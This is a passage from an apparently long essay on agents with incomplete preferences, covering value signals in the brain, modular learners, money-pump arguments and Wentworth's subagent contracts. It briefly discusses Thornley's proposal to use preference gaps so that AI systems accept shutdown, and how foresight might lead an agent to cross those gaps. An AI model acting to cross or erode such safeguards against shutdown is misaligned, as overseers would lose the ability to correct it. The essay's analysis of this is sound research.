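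A single value signal could also explain much of the 2004 result. People discount delayed money, so a choice that includes money today is worth more to them, and brain areas that track value should be more active during that choice.

Later studies mostly favour this interpretation. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, finds that choosing the smaller, sooner reward and judging a reward's value involve largely the same areas, including the ventral striatum. Only the frontal pole was specific to impulsive choices. No area was consistently more active across experiments when people chose the later reward, but there may have been too few suitable experiments to find one. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward than the sooner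 one. We would expect the opposite if this area housed an impatient subagent. The result makes sense if the area tracks value, since people who usually dislike waiting will wait only for something that is worth a lot to them.

So the brain probably isn't divided into an impatient part and a patient part along these lines. The imaging results don't rule out subagents in general, because a scan averages over many neurons and could miss competing groups within one area. A value signal could also be the sum of signals from several parts. But if the brain assigns a single value to every option before choosing, it can compare any two options, so it has no preferential gaps, even if its parts conflicted earlier.

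### Learners with a module for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that it is still unclear whether the brain converts all its needs into a common currency. They built artificial learners to test whether keeping needs separate has any advantage.

Each learner moved around a grid that contained four resources in different places, and could see only the squares next to its own. It had four internal levels, like the levels of water and sugar in a body. Each level fell slightly with every step and rose when the learner found the matching resource. The aim was to keep all four levels at 5. One kind of learner had a single neural network and a single reward for bringing the levels closer to 5 overall. The other kind had four networks, or modules, each with a reward for just one level.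 Both kinds received the same information and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The modular learner added its modules' scores for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the food module scores north at 5 and south at 1, while the water module scores north at 2 and south at 4. The totals are 7 for north and 5 for south, so the learner goes north. The modules have lasting, conflicting goals, but the water module can't block the move.

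The unified learner did well only after a carefully chosen period of random moves at the start, while the modular learner did as well or better with almost none. When the food module determines the move, the learner visits places that the water module would not have chosen, and the water module learns from them too.

Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20. The modular learner kept the other three levels stable, but the unified learner did not and showed no clear sign of recovering.

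This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of having modules, because the unified learner's reward formula shrinks the reward for meeting other needs when one level is far from its target. The reward is the reduction in D, which is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of each level's distance from its target. If only one level is off target, by 1, correcting it lowers D from 1 to 0. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target, the same correction lowers D only from about 225.002 to 225, so the reward is about 1/450 as large. The modules' rewards don't shrink in this way, because each depends on only one level. A unified learner whose reward simply added up the needs would also have avoided this problem, and might have coped much better.

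*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper from the same project, tested more environments and larger numbers of needs. Modular learners again adapted better to change, and they still met their needs well as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

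The simulations suggest why evolution might favour separate modules, and they support this better than Wentworth's claim that random changes damage committees less. But they aren't evidence about brains, because the researchers built in the modules. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of how internal needs shape motivation, classes the modules as subagents that compete when the learner selects an action. Showing that people are built this way would require finding similar modules in the brain. Some neuroscientists report value signals specific to one kind of reward, such as food or water. These are closer to the right kind of evidence, although a signal that tracks the value of water may not be a subagent that can pursue water by itself.

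### Does any part have a veto?

In weakness of will, the most familiar kind of inner conflict, one part of a person often seems to act without the consent of the rest. Suppose a man who has resolved to quit smoking lights a cigarette. If the part of him that made the resolution could veto any change it disliked, he would not light it. Sebo (2014) gives an account of this kind in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, arguing that people can rationally do what they think is best for "part of me" while acting against what they think is best for "me".

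The veto rule may describe procrastination fairly well, though it can't explain giving in to temptation. People put off a tax return for weeks, stay in a job they have decided to leave or lie in bed after the alarm. In these cases nothing changes, which is what the rule predicts when a single part of the mind objects.

In a discussion of *Why Subagents?*, one reader objected that people with a lot of akrasia seem to have tugs-of-war inside them rather than unanimous agreement. Another replied that unanimity isn't literally necessary. In some situations there are subagents strong enough to block a decision, and if we ignore those that are too weak or don't care, the rest look like a committee that has to agree. The second reader conceded that this is "a little handwavy and metaphorical". Sotala takes a similar position in his essay. He thinks people can change their behaviour when the mind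 as a whole judges the new behaviour better and no heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, blocks it.

This reply can account for the smoker, because the part that made the resolution was too weak that evening to count as a member of the committee. But then the committee's membership changes from one decision to the next, and we infer which parts were on it from what the person did. Unless someone can measure a part's strength in advance, the reply can explain any choice.

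It also turns the veto into a matter of degree. In Sotala's model a protector can't simply block a change. Its bids carry a lot of weight, but the other parts' bids can outweigh them. A true veto would hold however much the other parts stood to gain. To tell the two apart, we could keep raising what the other parts would gain from a change and see whether the person ever gives in. Eric might turn down $100 to say no to his boss but accept $100,000. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because the protector might also want the money for the safety it would buy, and a committee member has no reason to veto a change it gains from.

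Many people refuse very large rewards for doing something that frightens them or seems wrong, so some concerns may come close to having a veto. But experiments on how people and animals settle conflicts mostly suggest that systems compete, and that their influence varies with practice, stress and need. An outsider would struggle to tell a part that usually wins from a part with a veto.

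## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes can have gaps in its preferences without wasting anything. Much writing on AI safety assumes the opposite. According to the usual argument, which Thornley (2023) summarizes in *There are no coherence theorems*, theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated plan*, meaning that the agent prefers another plan that was available. On this argument, sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated plans, so they will maximize expected utility.

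Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found that none proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that amount to maximizing expected utility, and has nothing to do with losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated plans, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

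That leaves money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how a sensible agent chooses. The most careful ones are in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Its arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume completeness, so its case for all four depends on its money pump for completeness.

### Two sequences of swaps

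In the pizza example, the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others. Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza, and a waiter offers to swap it for anchovy and then, if the agent accepts, to swap the anchovy for mushroom. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with a mushroom pizza when it could have kept the pepperoni. Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with a pump of this form.

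Now suppose the agent holds mushroom and follows the veto rule. The waiter offers to swap it for anchovy and, if the agent accepts, will then offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The committee's second member, which likes anchovy least, vetoes the first swap, so the agent never gets pepperoni, even though both members prefer it to mushroom.

Both pumps are *non-forcing*, because the agent's preferences permit the loss without requiring it. In the first sequence, the agent could refuse either swap. In the second, it could accept both, since only the veto rule keeps it on mushroom.

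How well an agent does therefore depends on what it does when it has no preference:

| At a gap, the agent | Starting with pepperoni | Starting with mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps what it has | Keeps pepperoni | Keeps mushroom, though it could have had pepperoni |
| Tosses a coin | Ends with mushroom one time in four | Keeps mushroom half the time |

The first sequence doesn't reliably make money, because the agent may stop at anchovy, and then the waiter has only exchanged one pizza for another. In the second sequence, nobody profits from the agent's mistake. Gustafsson does not treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because some endless series of offers make everyone miss one. Suppose each offer adds money to what you have, but accepting every offer costs you all of it and more. You have to stop somewhere, and wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later.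 This reasoning doesn't apply to the second pizza sequence, which has only two offers and a best place to stop.

### A pump built on caution

Gustafsson accepts that the first sequence doesn't force a loss, but he uses the same structure to derive a rule of caution. His version ends with a slightly worse copy of what the agent started with, such as the same pizza at an extra cost.

He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so accepting both swaps is irrational. If nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the pepperoni is gone and the agent doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom, so it must be the first. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so giving up the pepperoni was irrational even if the agent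 goes on to keep the anchovy.

This caution doesn't always help. Suppose one table offers anchovy pizza for free and pepperoni for $1, while another offers pepperoni for free and anchovy for $1. Whichever table the agent picks, it may end up paying for a pizza that was free at the other.

Gustafsson then constructs a longer pump in which caution itself causes the loss. To put it in terms of pizzas, suppose that the agent cares about a dollar or two, but not enough to close the gap between pepperoni and anchovy. It holds a pepperoni pizza, and the waiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

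1. Pay $1 and keep the pepperoni.
2. Pay $2 and keep the pepperoni.
3. Swap the pepperoni for anchovy.
4. Swap the pepperoni for anchovy and pay $1.

If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the pepperoni for nothing. To see what a cautious agent does, start from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, it has no preference between free pepperoni and anchovy for $1, so it might accept.
- At the third, refusing risks paying $1 for an anchovy pizza that is now free. Caution requires it to take the free one.
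- At the second, it is in effect choosing between pepperoni for $2 and free anchovy. It has no preference, so it might pay the $2.
- At the first, refusing therefore risks paying $2 to keep the pepperoni. Caution requires it to pay $1 now.

The agent pays $1 for a pizza it could have kept for free, and on Gustafsson's principles each step was either required or not irrational. He calls this money pump "forcing" because rationality requires the agent to accept the first offer. But the agent's preferences alone don't require this, since it prefers free pepperoni to pepperoni for $1 and pays only because it fears what it might do later. A committee with vetoes would refuse all four offers, since each makes at least one member worse off.

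Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the answers. So the argument, if it works, doesn't require anyone to rank everything in advance. The woman in the first section who never ranked her other four objects might have complete preferences in Gustafsson's sense, but the lawyer-clarinettist, who has compared the careers and still can't rank them, would not.

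### Refusing what is worse than something you turned down

Thornley replies that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up pepperoni for anchovy will then refuse mushroom. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy.

He proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so both options left after turning down X would be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have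 taken X and never faced this choice.

The policy also defeats Gustafsson's longer pump. An agent that has turned down free anchovy won't accept anchovy for $1 at the fourth offer, and one that has refused to pay $1 for its pepperoni won't pay $2. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to free pepperoni or free anchovy. Free pepperoni is better than pepperoni for $1 and free anchovy is no worse, so a cautious agent will now refuse to pay. Without the policy, it would pay only because it expected to choose carelessly later.

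However, the policy, read literally, doesn't help the agent that starts with mushroom. That agent hasn't turned anything down before it is offered anchovy, so it can refuse and keep the mushroom without violating the policy. It needs to compare whole plans to get to pepperoni.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule that does this. He was answering *Why Not Subagents?*, which claims that gaps in their preferences lead agents to follow dominated plans.

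He starts with *Strong Maximality*, a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent following this rule first eliminates every option to which it prefers another. It then eliminates every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. It may choose any option that remains.

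Bradley illustrates the kind of ranking he has in mind with a teacher who knows only roughly how good her students are. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths, and they are too close to separate in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol each clearly beat the other in one subject, so she ranks them as equals. Ann and Carol are too close to separate in either subject, so she leaves them unranked relative to each other. Suppose she has one prize to give. Bob is eliminated because Ann ranks above him. Nobody ranks above Carol, but Strong Maximality eliminates her too because she is equal to Bob, so the prize goes to Ann.

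The teacher's ranking isn't transitive. Bradley thinks rationality requires only a weaker condition, *Suzumura consistency*, under which if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last can't be strictly better than the first. Preferences meet this condition exactly when they have a completion. When preferences are transitive, as with the pizzas, Strong Maximality just requires that you prefer nothing else on the menu to what you choose.

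Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* applies this to plans and adds a way to break ties. At each point, the agent finds the plans acceptable by Strong Maximality, given what it can still get. Among these, it passes over any it ruled out earlier, when something better was available. The agent uses the past only to break ties between acceptable plans, so the rule never requires it to choose something it likes less.

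The agent that starts with pepperoni could end up with any of the three pizzas, but it rules out mushroom because it prefers pepperoni. It may keep the pepperoni or take the anchovy. If it takes the anchovy and the waiter then offers mushroom, it keeps the anchovy because it has already ruled out mushroom, even though it prefers neither pizza to the other.

The agent that starts with mushroom can also end up with any of the three, so it again rules out ending with mushroom. It has to accept the anchovy, and may then keep it or switch to pepperoni.

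In this second case, the rule conflicts with the veto rule. The committee's second member scores anchovy below mushroom, so it loses if the agent stops at anchovy. Both members score pepperoni above mushroom, so both would gain if the committee approved the two swaps as a package. But once the agent holds anchovy, the first member has its favourite pizza and a reason to veto the second swap. The committee would need a way to hold that member to the package, such as a contract between the subagents.

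Petersen proves results for agents that plan in different ways. A *naive* agent picks an acceptable plan at each step without considering whether it will follow through. A *sophisticated* agent works backwards from the last choice, as in Gustafsson's longer pump. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later comes to prefer something else.

| Agent | Rule | Result |
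|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look ahead | Strong Maximality | Its preferences never force a loss, but may permit one |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Avoids dominated plans, with one restriction under uncertainty |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | May follow a dominated plan |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Avoids dominated plans, without that restriction |
| Resolute | Sticks to an acceptable plan | Avoids dominated plans, but may have to act against its later preferences |

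The first row seems to contradict Gustafsson, who claims to have a forcing pump, but he and Petersen define "forcing" differently. Petersen counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's preferences compel the agent to go along with it, whereas Gustafsson also counts what his principle of caution requires.

For naive agents, the results require that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choices and arranges the options accordingly. Petersen also assumes that the number of plans is finite and that the agent's preferences don't change along the way. Under uncertainty, the results concern how the agent could judge plans beforehand, so a good plan can still turn out badly.

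According to Petersen, ordinary Strong Maximality fails because it doesn't satisfy Set Expansion. This property requires that if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, adding more options leaves either both acceptable or neither. The pizza example violates it, because adding pepperoni to a menu of anchovy and mushroom makes only mushroom unacceptable. An agent that works backwards first compares just anchovy and mushroom, and mushroom seems acceptable because pepperoni is on an earlier branch. Dynamic Strong Maximality solves the problem by keeping the result of the wider comparison.

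### How much memory and foresight this takes

An agent that freely swaps between options it can't rank, and forgets what it has turned down, can lose an unlimited amount of money. The waiter offers it anchovy in exchange for its pepperoni, then offers the pepperoni back for the anchovy and a dollar, and repeats. A dollar is never enough to make the agent prefer keeping the anchovy, because it compares each offer only with what it holds at the time. If it decides each offer by a coin toss, it loses an average of one dollar every four offers.

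To prevent this, the agent in this example only has to remember how much money it had when it last gave up each pizza, and refuse to take that pizza back with less. In general, an agent with transitive preferences can forget an option it has turned down if it has also turned down a better one, because anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the better one. The agent may still have to remember many options if its preferences have many gaps.

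An agent with no memory can protect itself by following the veto rule. Every swap it accepts is an improvement, so what it holds never gets worse. But it also refuses to swap to an option it can't rank against its current one, even when that would lead to something better, as happened with the mushroom pizza. The veto rule would suit an agent that can't trust its records and faces people who want its money, but it is a bad rule for an agent with many opportunities and few enemies.

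An agent needs foresight to cross a gap safely, but it will often have only a rough idea of what comes next. Suppose the agent with the mushroom pizza thinks the waiter will offer pepperoni after the anchovy with probability *p*. It could plan to take the anchovy now and the pepperoni if offered. This plan has an expected score of 3 − *p* on the first concern and 1 + 2*p* on the second, while keeping the mushroom scores 1 and 2. The plan is always better on the first concern, and it is at least as good on the second when *p* is one half or more. Keeping the mushroom is a mistake only in that case. When *p* is lower, the agent has a gap between the two plans and may choose either.

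If the agent has never considered that the waiter might offer pepperoni, it may keep the mushroom and regret it. Petersen points out that agents with complete preferences have the same problem. Someone who is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, and doesn't know about the second offer, may also keep the mushroom.

### Should past options affect present choices?

Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences assumes *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on what you can still get. His agents may remember everything, but on this principle the options they have lost can't make a remaining option irrational. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that he seems to assume agents have no memory, which isn't quite his assumption.

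Gustafsson applies this principle to a requirement close to Thornley's and Petersen's, that you follow a plan you have adopted unless you prefer to depart from it. He agrees that it would block his money pump for completeness, but he can't see why departing from the plan would be irrational. The agent ruled out anchovy at $1 only because it could have had anchovy for free. By the fourth offer the free anchovy is gone, so refusing anchovy at $1 for that reason would be an instance of the sunk-cost fallacy.

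People who commit the sunk cost fallacy usually choose something worse because of what they have already spent, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The policy can't have this effect, because it applies only where the agent has no preference among the remaining options and has to choose some other way. The agent could go by the order of the menu or a coin toss, and Gustafsson gives no reason why it may not go by what it turned down earlier. His argument shows at most that the agent may rationally take the anchovy for $1, not that it must.

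Gustafsson has a further argument against relying on the policy. Suppose the agent holds pepperoni and is certain that, if it takes the anchovy, it will refuse the mushroom. It seems free to take the anchovy, since it has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni and won't end up with anything else. Gustafsson's principle of caution still forbids the swap. He replies that the agent's certainty makes no difference, because his derivation of the principle doesn't depend on what the agent believes it will do. But this looks more like a reason to doubt the derivation, since an agent that is sure it won't take the mushroom has nothing to be cautious about.

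We can doubt the premise that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, which uses the set of complete rankings between which an agent is undecided. In the pizza example, swapping pepperoni for anchovy is right on the ranking that puts anchovy first, and swapping anchovy for mushroom is right on the ranking that puts anchovy last. But the two swaps together are wrong on every ranking in the set, because none puts mushroom above pepperoni. Gustafsson objects that a requirement on whole sequences can't guide anyone, because it doesn't make a choice irrational at any single moment. The objection is fair if the question is what rationality demands at each moment. But an agent can build the requirement into how it breaks ties, as Petersen's does, and the rule then guides every choice.

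Even if Gustafsson is right, it doesn't follow that capable agents will have complete preferences. Thornley distinguishes between what rationality requires of an agent and what advanced AI systems will be like. Gustafsson is concerned with the first. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely, but he doesn't claim that people with such preferences would do badly in practice. To predict that AI systems will develop complete preferences, one would have to show that preferential gaps make them do worse in the situations they face. A system that breaks ties in the way Thornley suggests would not do worse, whether or not rationality requires it to break them that way.

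### The same problems with complete preferences

An agent with complete preferences still needs foresight. For example, one way to complete the pizza preferences is to prefer pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. An agent with these preferences that considers only the current offer will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and miss the pepperoni, as the vetoing committee did.

An agent with complete preferences can also be exploited if its indifference is not transitive. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers a free trip to Boston to the same trip for $1, but is indifferent between either of these and a free trip to Austin. They could swap the free Boston trip for the Austin trip, and then swap that for the $1 Boston trip. Gustafsson says that a version of his money pump for preferential gaps works against this person too.

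Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, argue that the pattern of answers the small-improvement test relies on need not be a problem for rational choice, and is arguably one only if the underlying ranking is complete. In the career example, only someone with a complete ranking would have to violate transitivity to give those answers.

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can avoid being exploited without remembering its past trades. If it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and gives up pepperoni for anchovy, then anchovy is at least as good to it as pepperoni, and therefore better than mushroom, so it will refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom. An agent with incomplete preferences needs a record of what it has turned down or a plan that it sticks to.

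## Does avoiding losses turn the agent into a maximizer?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated plans if it remembers what it has turned down and compares whole plans. But an agent that plans this carefully might no longer behave as though it had gaps. Wentworth came to believe something close to this. In 2023, four years after he proposed the committee model, he and David Lorell argued against it in *Why Not Subagents?*. They claim that a committee with vetoes misses opportunities, and that its members can fix this by signing a contract that turns the committee into a maximizer of one utility function. Soares had persuaded Wentworth of this more than a year earlier. Wentworth wrote the argument up because it threatens Thornley's proposal to use gaps to make AI systems accept shutdown.

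### The contract

In the essay, two friends share a pizza and get several random offers to change it, but the argument is easier to follow with a single offer. In the committee from the pizza example, the first member scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, and the second scores them 2, 3 and 1. A restaurant gives the committee a mushroom pizza with probability 1/4 or an anchovy pizza with probability 3/4. If the committee gets mushroom, the waiter offers to swap it for anchovy, and if it gets anchovy, he offers to swap it for pepperoni.

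| What the members allow | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | First member expects | Second member expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither swap | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both swaps | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Mushroom → anchovy always, anchovy → pepperoni one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Under the veto rule, the committee never swaps, because the second member blocks the move from mushroom to anchovy and the first blocks the move from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each might gain by giving up its veto if the other does too.

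The first member would refuse to sign an agreement to drop both vetoes here. The committee starts with anchovy so often that this member would lose its favourite pizza more often than gain it, and its expected score would fall from 2.5 to 2.25.

The essay's solution is to randomize. The second member always allows its swap, and a random draw at the signing decides whether the first member must allow the other swap. If there is a one-in-three chance that the first member must allow it, the committee still ends up with anchovy three quarters of the time, but the rest of the time it gets pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both members gain, however strongly they feel about anchovy.

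Both members would also benefit from any other contract in which the first member has to give way with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. Near 1/6, almost all of the gain goes to the first member, and near 2/3, almost all of it goes to the second, so they have a reason to bargain over the probability.

*Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, C is anchovy. A committee with strongly incomplete preferences can find a contract of this kind whenever it sometimes gets offers to swap A for C and sometimes gets offers to swap C for B. Allowing more of the first swap makes C more common, and allowing more of the second makes it less common, so some combination leaves C exactly as common as before while replacing some of the A with B.

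The essay also proves the earlier claim that a single utility function fits preferences that are not strongly incomplete. The proof starts with groups of options that have no preferences inside them, and merges groups until, for any two, the agent prefers some option in one to some option in the other. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and Z is in Y's group. The agent can't lack a preference between X and Z, because Z would then be unranked against both X and Y, which is strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Z to X either, because it would then prefer Z to Y, and there are no preferences inside a group. So it prefers X to Z. Repeating this step shows that it prefers everything in X's group to everything in Y's, so the groups form a ranking.

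The members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until one utility function describes the whole committee. With three pizzas, one contract is enough. If the draw requires the first member to give way, the committee ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If it doesn't, the committee ranks anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom and won't swap either for the other, like an agent that values them equally and keeps whichever it has.

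### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' functions, with a positive weight for each, if three conditions hold. First, the group and every member rank lotteries by expected utility. Second, the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Third, the group prefers one lottery to another whenever some members prefer it and none prefers the other.

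Harsanyi assumed that the group has complete preferences, so his theorem can't show that a committee must acquire them. A related argument about plans doesn't need this assumption. We can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are the two members' expected scores. If the committee can randomize between plans, the points it can reach fill a polygon, and the undominated plans lie along its upper right edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on this edge so that no part of the polygon lies above the line. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and no other plan has a higher weighted sum at those weights.

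For the contract with the one-in-three draw, the weights are 2/3 for the first member and 1/3 for the second. The contract's weighted score is about 2.33, and the veto rule's is about 2.08. Anchovy and pepperoni tie at these weights, so the committee can leave the choice between them to chance.

The weights don't have to exist before the agent chooses. Suppose now that the agent starts with mushroom or anchovy with equal probability and gets the same offers. It has four plans, leaving randomization aside:

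| Swaps the agent accepts | First concern | Second concern | Best when the first concern's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 2 | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Only mushroom → anchovy | 3 | 1 | Above 2/3 |
| Only anchovy → pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | Below 1/3 |
| Neither | 2 | 1.5 | Never |

Refusing both swaps is the only dominated plan. An agent with gaps in its preferences may choose any of the other three, and an observer can find weights that make any of them best. The observer might conclude that the agent is a maximizer with those weights, even if it picked the plan by rolling a die.

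Harsanyi's theorem also requires the members to agree about probabilities. Suppose the first member thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and the second thinks there is a 10% chance. One plan gives them anchovy if it rains and pepperoni if it stays dry, and another does the reverse. Both members prefer the first plan, because each thinks it will probably get its favourite pizza. The first member's expected utility is 2.9 from the first plan and 2.1 from the reverse, and the second member's is 2.8 and 1.2.

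A single maximizer that shares this preference must either think rain is more likely than not and prefer anchovy, or think rain is less likely than not and prefer pepperoni. It can't combine one member's forecast with the other's taste. Philippe Mongin proved more generally in 1995 that if the members differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, a single maximizer that shares all their unanimous strict preferences has to copy one member.

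Different beliefs can also prevent the members from agreeing on a contract. Suppose the first member thinks the committee will start with anchovy 90% of the time, and the second thinks 60%. If the second member always allows its swap, the first will sign only if it gives way less than about 22% of the time, but the second will sign only if the first gives way more than a third of the time. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this problem and suggests that the members might solve it with bets or insurance, since people who disagree about the odds can both expect to gain from a bet.

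### What the contract refutes

Thornley objects that the argument refutes only a short-sighted use of the veto rule, because the committee in the essay considers one offer at a time. An agent that compares whole plans would never refuse both swaps in the example with equal odds. It would choose one of the other three plans, and no contract could give it anything it prefers to that plan. Petersen similarly argues that an agent following his rule has a reason to complete its preferences only if it strictly prefers some commitment to what it would do anyway, and he has proved that no such commitment exists.

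This reply needs a qualification for the example in which the committee usually starts with anchovy. Without randomization, no plan in that example is better for both concerns than refusing both swaps. Accepting both swaps, or only the swap to pepperoni, is worse for the first concern, and accepting only the swap to anchovy is worse for the second. Refusing both is a mistake only if the agent can choose its plan at random and then stick to the result.

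*Why Not Subagents?* concedes that its subagents oddly ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts. It offers two defenses. A designer, evolution or a training process might do the planning for a short-sighted trader. Alternatively, the subagents could score each pizza by what they can expect to trade it for. In a town full of vegetarians who want to get rid of sausage pizzas, a mushroom pizza would be valuable even to someone who disliked it. But its value would fall during the evening as the chances to trade ran out, so the contract would have to specify a policy for the whole evening instead of a fixed ranking.

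The timing of the contract also matters, because the members gain on average over starting pizzas they don't yet know. Once the committee is holding anchovy, the first member already has its favourite pizza and gains nothing by giving way. If the committee is holding mushroom and expects only one offer, the second member has no reason to allow the swap. Someone or something therefore has to hold the members to the contract after they learn which pizza they start with. Ainslie's successive selves, who bargain over whether to wait for a larger reward, have the same difficulty.

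Bargaining can also use up resources or fail for lack of information. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics applies when a buyer and a seller each keep secret how much they value something, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. Roughly, no procedure can then make them trade whenever both would benefit, unless an outsider subsidizes it. The members can agree to the contract with the one-in-three draw without knowing how strongly the other feels, since both can see that it replaces mushroom with pepperoni. But either might hold out for a better share, or hide what it knows about how often each offer will come.

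These costs also weaken the essay's challenge to economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent. The essay says that if gaps in a market's preferences leave possible gains for everyone, a third party could earn a share of those gains by arranging the contracts. That is true, but the gaps can persist if finding and enforcing the contracts would cost more than the gains are worth.

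### Trammelling

Even if an agent with preference gaps has no reason to sign a contract, a long series of choices might make it behave as if its preferences were complete. This effect is called *trammelling*. Petersen takes it to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent is permitted to choose.

He argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows which offers might come. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, anyone can predict that it will drink. But it could have set off in either direction, so the prediction doesn't show that it preferred the water.

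Besides this argument about how to interpret behaviour, Petersen proves theorems about agents that meet offers they had never considered. No trammelling occurs if the unexpected offers only provide new routes to the same final options, but new final options can cause some. Suppose the agent chooses anchovy over pepperoni, believing that this is its last choice, and the waiter then offers mushroom. Under Petersen's rule, the agent always refuses mushroom because it could have had pepperoni. Someone who saw only this last choice would wrongly infer that the agent prefers anchovy to mushroom.

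Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two options from different classes. If the best option from each class is available, the agent may choose any of these best options, whatever unexpected offers it has received. In the pizza example, one class contains mushroom and pepperoni, and the other contains only anchovy. The agent may therefore always choose either pepperoni or anchovy when both are available.

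This result assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. Also, not every set of options divides into such classes. The menu in *Why Not Subagents?* also includes a plain cheese pizza, which both friends like least. The agent can rank cheese against both anchovy and mushroom, but can't rank anchovy against mushroom, so cheese would have to belong to two classes. Any option that is worse than everything else causes the same problem, and most realistic menus contain one.

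Wentworth replied that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the first step, where the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans. From then on, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour this plan. Petersen answered that the agent might pick a different plan if it faced the same choice again, which a complete ranking would fail to predict. Wentworth was more interested in whether an agent that is supposed to have no preference between two kinds of outcome will ever spend resources to get one instead of the other.

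Repeating the pizza problem with equal odds gives Wentworth's point some support. Suppose the agent faces the problem on Monday and again on Tuesday, and each concern's total is the sum of its scores for the two days. If the agent plans each day separately, it might accept only the swap to anchovy on Monday and only the swap to pepperoni on Tuesday. Each plan is acceptable for its own day, but together they give the concerns totals of 4.5 and 3.5, less than the 5 and 4 they would get if the agent accepted both swaps on both days.

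An agent that plans the two days together will rule out this combination. The more choices it plans together, the more closely they have to fit a single set of weights. The agent can still choose among many plans, and so among many sets of weights. If it can't randomize, it may even choose a plan that isn't best under any weights. But once an agent that plans far ahead has chosen its plan, it can be hard to distinguish from a maximizer.

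Foresight can also lead an agent to cross its gaps reliably. For example, Petersen's rule requires the agent to swap mushroom for anchovy because it could go on to get pepperoni. One participant in the discussion saw this as a deep obstacle to using gaps for safety, because the hope was that the agent would never act to cross a gap. Petersen pointed out that the agent may still end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, so the gap between those two remains. Both points are right, but a designer who relied on the agent to stay on one side of a gap would need a further safeguard.

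### Training agents to have gaps

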